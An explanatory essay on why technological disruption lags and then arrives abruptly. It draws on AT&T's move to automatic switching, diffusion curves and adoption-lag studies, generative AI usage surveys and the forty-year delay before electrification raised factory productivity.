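# Why technology-driven disruption often lags for years and then arrives abruptly

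## What does it mean for disruption to lag and then arrive abruptly?

Many new technologies work for years or decades before they change an economy, and then much of the change comes within a few years. The American telephone network is an extreme case of the delay. Almon Strowger invented automatic switching in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated American telephony for about a century, did not replace the last manual exchange in its network until about ninety years later. Operators at that exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, connected local calls by hand until Pacific Bell started dial service there on 4 June 1978.

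### One technology, many dates

People who disagree about how fast a technology "arrived" often have different events in mind. For automatic switching, these events spread over most of a century, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023), which draws on company archives, newspapers and the census.

| Event | Meaning | Automatic switching in the United States |
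|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone produces a working version | March 1889 |
| Useful capability | The technology does a given job as well as the existing method | About 1917, for large cities |
| First adoption | A user puts it to regular work | By 1904 at small independent companies; November 1919 at AT&T |
| Majority adoption | More than half of the potential users have it | Between 1930 (32% of AT&T's system) and 1940 (60%) |
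| Intensive use | Most or all of the adopter's activity runs on it | Complete in 1978 |
| Effect on productivity and jobs | Output per worker or the number of workers changes | City by city, after each local changeover |
| Change in law and institutions | Legislators, regulators and other bodies respond | Congressional hearings on operators' jobs by about 1940 |

The length of the lag depends on which endpoints are used. Automatic switching was invented 89 years before the last manual exchange closed, but it took somewhere between 13 and 23 years to go from being able to match a big-city switchboard to serving half of AT&T's system. A forecaster who treats 89 years as the usual wait for a technology that already works will expect disruption far too late.

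Useful capability is the hardest of these dates to pin down, because it depends on the job. Strowger's system suited some small rural exchanges early on, where the telephone company struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. But AT&T's pilots in the early 1900s showed no real savings or improvement in quality over manual service. Its engineers needed until about 1917 to make automatic switching as fast and accurate as the operators.

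The line between adoption and intensity of use also depends on who counts as the adopter. Adoption is the first use of a technology by a person, firm or institution, and intensity of use is how much of the adopter's activity then relies on it. If AT&T is treated as a single adopter, it adopted automatic switching in November 1919 and used it more intensively over the next six decades. If each town is treated as an adopter, those decades were a period of diffusion, the spread of adoption and use through a population. A 1920 survey asking companies whether they used automatic switching would have counted AT&T as a yes, even though operators still handled nearly all of its calls.

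Jobs followed yet another timetable. The number of telephone operators rose from roughly 140,000 in the 1920 census to nearly 190,000 in 1930, even though dial service had reached a third of AT&T's system by then. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of operators fell sharply in cities that switched to dial, but the network as a whole was growing fast enough that the national total still rose.

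Arguments about AI run into the same ambiguity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, describes a camp that expects slow diffusion and thinks it should be measured by deep integration into the economy rather than by user sign-ups. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a similar distinction to argue for gradual change. They separate new methods, products that use those methods, and decisions to use the products, each with its own timescale. Diffusion comes last, and according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they use the word more broadly than usual, to cover changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms. Separating the stages is sound practice, but it does not settle how long any of them will take.

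### Complements, incumbents and general-purpose technologies

A complement is something else that makes a technology more valuable, such as equipment, skills, organisation, infrastructure or law. Dial telephones needed many complements, including new handsets, directories and numbers. The economist Shane Greenstein, in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), recounts how MP3 compression solved the engineering problem of moving music across networks, while copyright law, record labels' incentives and payment habits all stood in the way of a legal market. Digital music needed licences and a convenient way to pay, which subscription streaming brought together over the following two decades.

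Long delays are common among new technologies but not inevitable. Technologies that need few complements can spread quickly. Hybrid seed corn required no dramatic change in farming practice, as Feigenbaum and Gross point out, and farmers adopted it quickly wherever it suited local conditions. Doctors also adopted antibiotics quickly in the mid-twentieth century.

An incumbent is the firm, occupation, technology or institution whose position a new technology threatens. An incumbent can also be the adopter. AT&T, for example, had built its whole business around manual switching and was also the main customer for the replacement.

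A general-purpose technology has many uses, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Most of the economic effect comes from the further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out the idea in 1995, observed that electric motors cut energy bills and also gave engineers the flexibility to design better factories. Research in the industries that use the technology becomes more productive as the technology improves.

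The concept of a general purpose technology is loosely defined. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, review a list of such technologies that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and even includes mass production, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) tests AI for breadth, continuous improvement and complementarity, and concludes that it meets all three criteria. Even if it does, the classification can't be used to date the disruption. If anything, a technology that owes much of its value to later inventions in other industries should take longer to have its full effect.

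Economists usually look for that effect in total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. Its growth is whatever remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Suppose output grows 4% in a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, and capital's share α is 0.3. Then TFP grows by 4 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 2.4%. In American manufacturing, TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute much of this surge to electric power.

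### How a smooth curve can surprise people

The simplest model of diffusion is the logistic curve, the best-known of the S-curves:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, t0 is the moment when that share reaches one half, and r sets the speed. The formula follows from assuming that the rate of new adoption is proportional both to the share who already have the technology and to the share who do not: dF/dt = rF(1 − F). If people pick up the technology from one another, adoption is slow at the beginning because there are few users to learn from, slow at the end because few people are left to convert, and fastest in the middle, when there are many of both.

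If r = 0.5 a year, the number of users grows by about 65% annually in the early years, but this adds few users because there are so few to begin with. The logarithm of the odds, F/(1 − F), rises by exactly r each year, so the time between two shares is the change in log-odds divided by r. Going from 0.1% to 10% raises the log-odds from −6.91 to −2.20, which takes 4.71/0.5, or about 9.4 years. Going from 10% to 50% takes only 4.4 more years, and reaching 90% takes another 4.4.

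An observer at year 9.4 would see that adoption had risen by an average of about one percentage point a year over the past decade. Extending that trend in a straight line gives roughly 15% for year 13.8, but the actual share that year is 50%. There was no breakthrough or price collapse in between, and r never changed. If the observer had plotted the log-odds instead, the points would have fallen on a straight line and the forecast would have been right.

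This is harder than it sounds because F is a share of *eventual* users, and nobody knows that number in advance. A product that will stall at 5% of households and one that will reach 95% can follow almost the same path while both are rare. Real adoption data also depart from the formula. AT&T's figures for 1930 and 1940 imply an r of about 0.12 for that decade. Running the curve backwards at that rate would put dial service at about 12% of the system in 1919, the year AT&T installed its first dial telephones. The Depression probably slowed adoption in the 1930s, and a formula with a constant r can't account for that.

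### Three meanings of "abrupt"

People sometimes call a change abrupt when they are seeing the steep middle of a smooth curve. This can happen with capability, meaning what a technology can do under test conditions, as well as with adoption. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no single jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years. Programs overtook the human champions during that fairly regular climb, but many people remember a single match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. Early data are useful for forecasting changes of this kind, and a forecaster mainly has to estimate the growth rate and guess where the curve will flatten, or which level people will care about.

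Abruptness can also mean a jump between two stable states. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, define a tipping point as a discontinuity between a system's current and future states. They distinguish direct tips, where a gradual change in a variable leads to a large jump in the same variable, from contextual tips, where the jump is in a different variable. A price that falls slowly until a whole market switches would be a contextual tip.

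According to *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a true tipping point needs self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, which means the change is hard to undo. The feedback must be strong enough for one unit of change to cause at least one more. The logistic curve has feedback but no threshold, so adoption can grow even from one user in a thousand. The equation dF/dt = rF(1 − F)(F − a) adds a threshold at the share a. With a = 0.2, a technology at 15% adoption falls back to zero, while one at 25% grows to saturation.

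Abrams and colleagues give the example of electric cars, where more cars bring more chargers, which make the next car more practical. This feedback would fit a logistic curve equally well, so it doesn't by itself show that there is a threshold. They also caution that a change can be abrupt without being fast. An ice sheet that collapses over millennia does so abruptly relative to the time it took to form. When adoption jumps between states, it may stay flat right up to the threshold, so past growth gives forecasters little warning. Underlying conditions, such as prices or the number of chargers, are more useful to watch. Reversing those conditions afterwards may not reverse the change.

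Abrupt change can also be a response to an outside shock. A trigger event is a dated shock after which a change that was already possible happens quickly. European immigration to the United States averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted it, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 closed it off. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial labour, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright treat this labour-market upheaval as one of two largely independent forces behind the productivity surge of the 1920s. The other was electrification, and nobody could have predicted the war from data on electric motors, however good.

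A hazard rate is the natural tool for forecasting shocks. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of a shock within ten years is 40% (1 − 0.95^10), but the year it will happen remains unknown. A forecaster can still work out beforehand which changes are already possible and would follow quickly if the shock came. The cases are hard to tell apart even afterwards, because the steep middle of a logistic curve, a market that has tipped and a reaction to a war can all look alike on a chart of annual sales.

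### Amara's law

Amara's law, a saying among forecasters, holds that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, but its origin is uncertain. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates Amara's wording to 1978. It also quotes a 1965 line by the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who contrasted one year with five or ten and called the thought "a modern maxim". Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara, told the journalist Matt Ridley in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that he expects the saying first appeared in some report from the 1960s or 1970s. He recalls that Amara saw it as a heuristic and felt uncomfortable having his name on it.

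Amara was right to be modest about the saying, which is an adage rather than a finding. It gives no length for either "run", so people can fit it to almost any history, and most of the examples they cite are technologies that eventually succeeded. For a technology that stalls at 5% of its expected market, the second half of the adage is wrong. Greenstein does offer plausible reasons for both errors in his Digitopoly column. Designers overlook the procurement rules, training and settled routines that slow a product down, and later nobody can foresee the combined effect of many firms' separate experiments.

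Part of the pattern can arise simply because people expect steady progress. On the logistic curve with r = 0.5, the climb from 0.1% to 99.9% takes 27.6 years. Someone who expects even progress over that span will predict 34% at year 9.4, when the true share is 10%, and 66% at year 18.2, when it is 90%. They will overestimate the share until the midpoint, just before year 14, and underestimate it afterward. Ridley reckons that people get a technology about right 15 years on, which is close to this midpoint, but only because of the chosen r. At the rate AT&T managed in the 1930s, the midpoint would come after nearly 58 years.

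## How long have the lags been, and are they getting shorter?

Amara's law doesn't specify how long the lag lasts, but economists have tried to measure it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The average is a poor guide to any single case because the lags vary widely. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which put the mean at 47 years, the standard deviation was 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for only 18%.

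### Dating adoption from the shape of a curve

Few countries recorded when someone there first used a tractor or a telephone. Comin and Hobijn therefore worked backwards from later figures, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of telephones. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Without its adjustments for income and for conditions that affect all technologies alike, their equation is roughly:

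log(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and a reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. Because of the last term, use grows quickly just after adoption and more slowly later. If c = 1, the term adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth in use five years after adoption, and about 2 points after fifty years. A country where growth in use is still slowing sharply probably started late. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down.

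The estimated lag averaged 42 years and ranged from 130 years for spinning spindles to 6 for the internet. These estimates are rough. A tenth of those for mail imply that a country adopted the technology at least five years before it was invented. Comin and Mestieri also discarded about 35% of their country-technology pairs as implausible or imprecise. The broad ranking of technologies is more reliable than any single figure.

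Their main finding is that adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, while the gap in how intensively they use technologies widened. New technologies now reach rich and poor countries at closer to the same time, but on average non-Western countries use them about half as intensively as Western ones. In their model, these two trends explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. Adoption lags caused much of that growth in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use did in the twentieth.

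Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. A forecaster who applies that curve to total use may therefore get the later years badly wrong.

Diffusion can be slow within a single rich country too. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) traced phrases linked to new technologies through patents, job postings and companies' earnings calls, and found that 56% of the most economically important technologies came from just two American locations, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor. Hiring for related jobs then takes around 50 years to disperse fully. The jobs require high skills at first and less skill later, but the most skilled work stays near the technology's birthplace for decades.

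### The evidence for acceleration

Lags appear to be getting much shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster throughout the two centuries they studied, so the acceleration began long before digital technology. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, and found that the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. On their fitted line, the typical lag is 77 years for a technology invented in 1820 and about 26 years for one invented in 1920.

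The same line would give solar power, which they date to 1954, a lag of 17 or 18 years, but their estimate is 56. The technologies they added to the older data show how much the estimated lag depends on the starting date and on what the statisticians count.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | What the data count | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954: Bell Labs creates a silicon solar cell | Electricity generated | 56 |
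| Electric cars | 1973: General Motors develops a prototype | Number of vehicles | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978: a reliable multi-megawatt turbine starts up in Denmark | Electricity generated | 23 |
| 2G mobile | 1991: launch in Finland | People within coverage | 8 |
| 3G mobile | 2001: public launch in Japan | People within coverage | 7 |
| 4G mobile | 2009: commercial launch in Norway | People within coverage | 2 |

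The lag for solar power is measured from the laboratory stage, while the lags for mobile networks are measured from launch, after years of development. The mobile figures also count people as soon as they live within range of a mast, whether or not they own a phone. Americans were already driving battery-powered cars in the 1890s, so measuring electric cars from then would give a lag of more than a century. The 37-year estimate hardly varies from country to country. It also points to 2010, the first year in the data, so it may partly reflect when the record-keeping began.

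Fink and colleagues report a far steeper fall in lags for inventions after 1990. But those inventions are only the three mobile generations, and operators could add each one to networks they already ran. For 2G, the method produced usable estimates in just 23 of 110 countries. All recent technologies also look quick because the data can't yet include late adopters. If a country adopts a 2009 invention after 30 years, that lag can't appear in the data until 2039.

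Consumer goods in a single country allow a cleaner comparison. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, examined 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual market, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. The logistic growth rate, r, therefore doubled from about 0.32 to 0.64 a year.

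Van den Bulte could explain almost all of this large acceleration by growth in household purchasing power, changes in the population, and changes in the kinds of products on sale. After he controlled for these factors and the business cycle, no trend remained. Forecasters therefore have little reason to assume that a product will spread faster just because it is newer. If it is expensive or incomes are stagnant, the past trend doesn't assure that it will spread quickly.

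He also found that products that needed large investments in infrastructure, such as radio, television and mobile phones, spread *faster* than others once they had reached 5% of households. This seems to contradict the idea that complements cause delay, but probably much of the waiting came earlier, while companies were building transmitters and networks. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the time between a product's development and its launch is long, and that the longer it is, the longer sales then take to peak. Measuring from launch, or from 5% of households, leaves out years of lag and so makes the delay look too short for products that depend on large systems.

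### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

The best-known evidence of faster diffusion now comes from generative AI, which produces text, images and other media on request. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64, using questions modelled on those government surveyors had asked about computers since 1984. They counted years from each technology's first mass-market product. The starting points were the release of the IBM PC in August 1981 for the personal computer, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI.

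AI use has grown much faster than internet use did. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) puts overall use at 45% in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with about 20% for the internet at the same age. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62% for May 2026. AI therefore took about three and a half years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in seven. Personal computers took 19 years to get from 20% to 70%.

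Most of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. In 2024, 34% of adults used AI outside their jobs, while 5% had used a computer at home in 1984. The gap at work was much smaller, with 27% of workers using AI after two years and 25% using computers after three. By 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed, 43% of American workers used AI at work. Survey results differ on the latest trend, and one of the three surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows shows a fall in use at work.

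The choice of starting date also matters here. Bick and colleagues, who chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT, acknowledge in a footnote that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977. Counted from that year, computers took seven years rather than three to reach a quarter of workers.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is between a cheap product and two expensive systems. Early computer users had to buy expensive hardware, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. People can try a chatbot for free on a device they already own, and by 2022 about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. Decades of spending on computers and networks had already provided the devices and connections that chatbots need. The rapid first use of AI is real, but this makes it less surprising. Bick and colleagues also point out that similar adoption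 at work does not imply similar benefits, since people will try something free even if they expect little from it.

The share of work hours that involve AI is much lower. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 39.2% of employed adults used AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but that AI assisted only 6.3% of work hours. In the third quarter of 2024, the figures were 28.2% and about 4.1%. If AI users work average hours, the assisted share of their time rose only from about 15% to 16%, so most of the growth came from new users rather than heavier use. The hours are uncertain because respondents choose from broad time brackets. Using 2025 data, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*, could only place the share of work hours between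 2.0% and 8.1%.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their main tasks they did with AI's help. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but its use never exceeded 70% among the people doing any one task. Experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen as people learn. Nobody can check whether this deepening was faster or slower with computers, because the 1984 questions behind the comparison covered only whether people used one.

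AI has so far repeated the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found across countries: first use spread almost immediately, but intensity of use varies widely. Fink and colleagues note that the United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic to generative AI at launch and around 25% a month later. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) compared each country's share of the use of Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a gap of more than twentyfold per working-age person. Use of other companies' products may be more evenly spread.

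### Technologies that never arrived

All the long-run averages above come from technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 from a set of 104, picking major ones with good data for both rich and poor countries, and assumed that these represent everything invented in the period. *Will It Ever Fly?*, a study of household durables, describes a sudden takeoff in sales as a feature of most successful products. An average lag of 42 years therefore measures the wait only for technologies that did spread, and a forecaster can't use it to estimate how likely it is that a technology will spread at all.

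Plenty of technologies lag for years and never take hold. John Logie Baird demonstrated three-dimensional television in 1928. Manufacturers brought it to the mass market in 2010, after the success of the film *Avatar*, and shipped tens of millions of sets within a few years. Sales figures from those years would have looked like a takeoff after a very long lag. But many buyers got 3D as part of a good television and seldom put on the glasses. Broadcasters closed their 3D channels, and by 2017 the last big manufacturers had dropped the format.

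Supersonic passenger flight entered service, but slower planes later replaced it on the same routes. Airlines took options on dozens of Concordes in the 1960s, but only the British and French national carriers bought any. Concorde showed that the technology worked, flying passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from the 1970s until 2003. But it burned too much fuel per passenger, and governments restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

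The videophone is harder to classify because the product failed, but the prediction that people would see each other on calls came true. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970, expecting a mass market. It found a few hundred customers and gave up within the decade, losing its investment. Video calls became common more than thirty years later, on laptops and mobile phones whose owners had bought the camera, screen and connection for other purposes.

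In 1975 the Picturephone and the solar panel both worked, and both cost far too much for an ordinary household. Solar panel adoption surged after a long lag, but an investor in 1975 could not have used the panels' history to decide which of the two to back.

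## Why did electric power take forty years to raise factory productivity?

An electric motor probably first drove American factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but manufacturing productivity surged only after the First World War. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow gains from computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Economists have since used electrification as the standard case of a technology whose benefits come late. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the switch to electric power from what engineers and factory managers wrote at the time.

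### The line-shaft factory

In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter countershafts and then down to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to drive the floors above. A large plant often had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers, which machine operators usually had to fill every day.

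Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. All the shafting turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, work stopped throughout the room.

### Three ways to use a motor

Factory owners at first replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, used one motor to drive 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and another to drive 500. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but the way power reached the looms did not change. Even replacing the engine did not always save money. By 1891 engineers had worked out that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for a small plant but more expensive for a large one, because big steam engines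 were fairly efficient and the young utilities charged a lot for large amounts of current.

In the second arrangement, group drive, each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting by 1892, or about 120 feet per motor. Managers could stop one department while the others kept working. The short shafts could also point in any direction, which allowed the Keating Wheel Company to build a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building. Group drive was still a major system during the First World War, and a General Electric engineer defended it for many uses as late as 1926.

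The third arrangement, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Managers could place machines in the order of the manufacturing steps, so that materials moved through the plant without doubling back. Overhead cranes could travel where belts had blocked them. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter and put in skylights. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. A growing firm could extend a building or move a machine while the rest of the plant kept running.

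Unit drive usually cost more to install. A group-drive shop needed fairly little total motor capacity, because the machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment. With unit drive, each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine, so a shop often needed five to seven times as much capacity.

### The small saving and the large one

Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy was usually only 0.5 to 3% of the total cost of production, so this saved at most 0.75% of total cost. Even the whole cost of driving the machinery, including equipment and maintenance, was probably close to 5% of the total.

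The larger gain was in output. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who often found that they produced 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. These figures probably overstate the gain, since disappointed firms had less reason to report their results and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors. But customers also reported large gains. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

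An engineer at Crocker's company recalled that many factories bought motors because salesmen promised lower coal bills, and then found other savings as well. Judging electric power in the 1890s by its effect on coal bills would have missed most of its value. But leading manufacturers understood the main advantage of unit drive by 1901, almost twenty years before the productivity surge, so ignorance can explain only the early part of the delay.

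### A smooth change in power and a jump in productivity

Steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900. The following figures come from Devine, with the productivity indexes rebased to 1899.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
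| 1909 | Just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

During the 1920s, factories raised their output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. Total factor productivity growth rose to 5.3% a year, and David and Wright found that it sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, which had already made unusually large gains in the 1910s. Recovery from wartime disruption does not fully explain the jump, because trend growth in labour productivity also rose, from 1.5% a year before the war to 5.1% after it.

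Electric motors spread at a similar pace in the 1910s and 1920s, but factory productivity grew slowly in the first decade and very fast in the second. The motors' share of the power driving factory machinery rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 points in the 1920s, which fits a logistic curve with a growth rate (r) of about 0.12 a year in both decades.

One likely reason is that horsepower figures don't distinguish a motor turning an old line shaft from one driving a single lathe. If factories mostly installed the first kind before 1919 and the second kind, known as unit drive, afterwards, a steady rise in electric power could have produced a sudden rise in output. Devine argues that this is roughly what happened, but nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used. He infers that unit drive became the main form in the 1920s from engineers' debates, the design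 of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities, so the central link in the standard account rests on indirect evidence.

### Old plants, costly power and scarce finance

David and Wright blame much of the delay on old factories that still worked. An owner who has already paid for a plant compares only its running costs with the full cost of a new one. Suppose a steam factory costs 100 a day to run, while an electric factory would cost 85 a day to run and another 25 a day to pay for the building and machines. The owner keeps the steam factory because switching would raise the daily cost from 100 to 110. A newcomer would also have to pay 20 a day for a new steam plant, bringing its daily cost to 120, and so chooses electricity.

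Suitable machines were also slow to appear. Toolmakers had always designed their products for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend.

Getting electricity was another obstacle. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. Ten years later, utilities powered 57% of factory motor capacity. Some utilities also offered technical help. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

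The factory-level returns from the American manufacturing census for these years no longer exist, so for a long time economists could test these explanations only on totals for whole industries. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found a substitute in the reports of North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing, which cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

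A simple comparison of electric and other mills could mislead, because well-managed mills may have been both more productive and quicker to electrify. Damron therefore estimated an equation of this form, using output data from 1912 onwards:

log(productivity) = β × electrified + mill effect + year effect

The mill effect removes any lasting difference between one mill and another, and the year effect removes shocks common to all of them. β is then the change in a mill's productivity when it electrified, relative to mills that did not. Labour productivity rose by about 10% and TFP by about 9%. Some mills may also have hired a better manager when they bought motors, and the method cannot separate that effect from the effect of electrification.

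Damron found no sign that electrified mills ran more night shifts or made better cloth. They used more power and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain in productivity, so Damron concludes that most of the gain came from rearranging the factory. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Those that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference that is not statistically significant. This fits Devine's account well, but the comparison doesn't control for lasting differences between mills, so fully electric mills may have been better in other ways.

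Most of the evidence that past investment delayed electrification comes from new mills. After 1915, new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity, well before the average mill did. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those 19 had bought existing factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Older mills powered by steam were more likely to convert than those powered by water. Damron sees the influence of past investment here too, but water power was also very cheap to run, so mills that used it had less to gain from switching.

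In industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to use electricity than those over 70 kilometres away. Factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than those over 70.

The evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. The gap falls to 9 points when Damron compares factories in the same industry, and to 3 points after a further adjustment for capital invested. Corporations mostly owned bigger factories. Lack of money may well have held back small owners, but the link between corporate ownership and electricity use does not establish that.

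### Quick gains near cheap power

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) suggests that electricity was slow to raise productivity because it was not yet worth its cost for most factories, rather than because manufacturers needed decades to learn how to use it. The paper tests this with data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Some industries, such as iron and steel, had needed a lot of power even before electricity, and electricity was cheap in cities close to hydroelectric plants. If cheap electricity raised productivity, these industries should have gained more relative to other industries in those cities than elsewhere.

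Near hydroelectric plants, electricity's effect on factory productivity was already visible by 1900. By 1920, productivity in an industry with high power needs (at the 75th percentile) had grown about 10% more, relative to one with low needs (at the 25th), in places within 70 kilometres of a plant. Industries in these places also changed their mix of workers and used more capital within ten years of electricity's arrival. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, ignoring location, they found the familiar long lag.

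On this evidence, much of the national delay was the time it took cheap power to reach most factories. But the evidence is limited. It measures value added per worker rather than TFP. The map of hydroelectric plants dates from 1912, so some of the plants may not have existed in 1900, although a rougher list from that year is also available. Figures for electricity use by city and industry survive only for 1920, so it is impossible to follow adoption and productivity together over time.

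The finding is also compatible with the idea that old plants delayed the switch to electricity. Factories that opened near Niagara Falls after cheap power became available there in 1895 could adopt group drive from the start because they had no old equipment to scrap. But cheap power spread gradually, so it alone does not explain why productivity jumped in a single decade.

### What was different about the 1920s

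The real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially after 1914–17, as several changes came together. Utilities had been replacing steam engines with turbines, which became cheaper per unit of power as they grew larger, and by about 1917 they used mainly turbines. Transmission lines let one large station serve many towns. State regulators largely replaced town governments in overseeing utilities, and under state regulation holding companies raised money for regional networks.

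The investment boom of the 1920s then gave many firms a reason to build new factories, where they could switch from group drive to unit drive. David and Wright found that output per unit of capital fell in all 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but rose in 15 of them during the 1920s. The increases were largest in the industries that electrified most.

Labour had also become much more expensive, as mass immigration ended and real wages rose by 50–70%. These changes had little to do with electricity, but they made replacing an old factory more worthwhile. In the example above, suppose that wages make up 60 of the steam factory's daily running cost of 100, and 35 of the electric factory's 85. A 50% rise in wages takes the steam factory to 130 a day and the electric one, including its capital, to 127.5. Replacement now saves money, even though the motor is the same. Owners with similar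 plants would reach that point at about the same time.

Employers also hired more selectively and kept workers longer, partly because one mistake could now disrupt a whole electrified line. David and Wright found that industries with large gains in output per worker also tended to have large gains in output per unit of capital, which suggests that the reorganised factories used both labour and capital better. If firms had simply bought machines to save on expensive workers, one would expect output per worker to rise most where output per unit of capital did worst.

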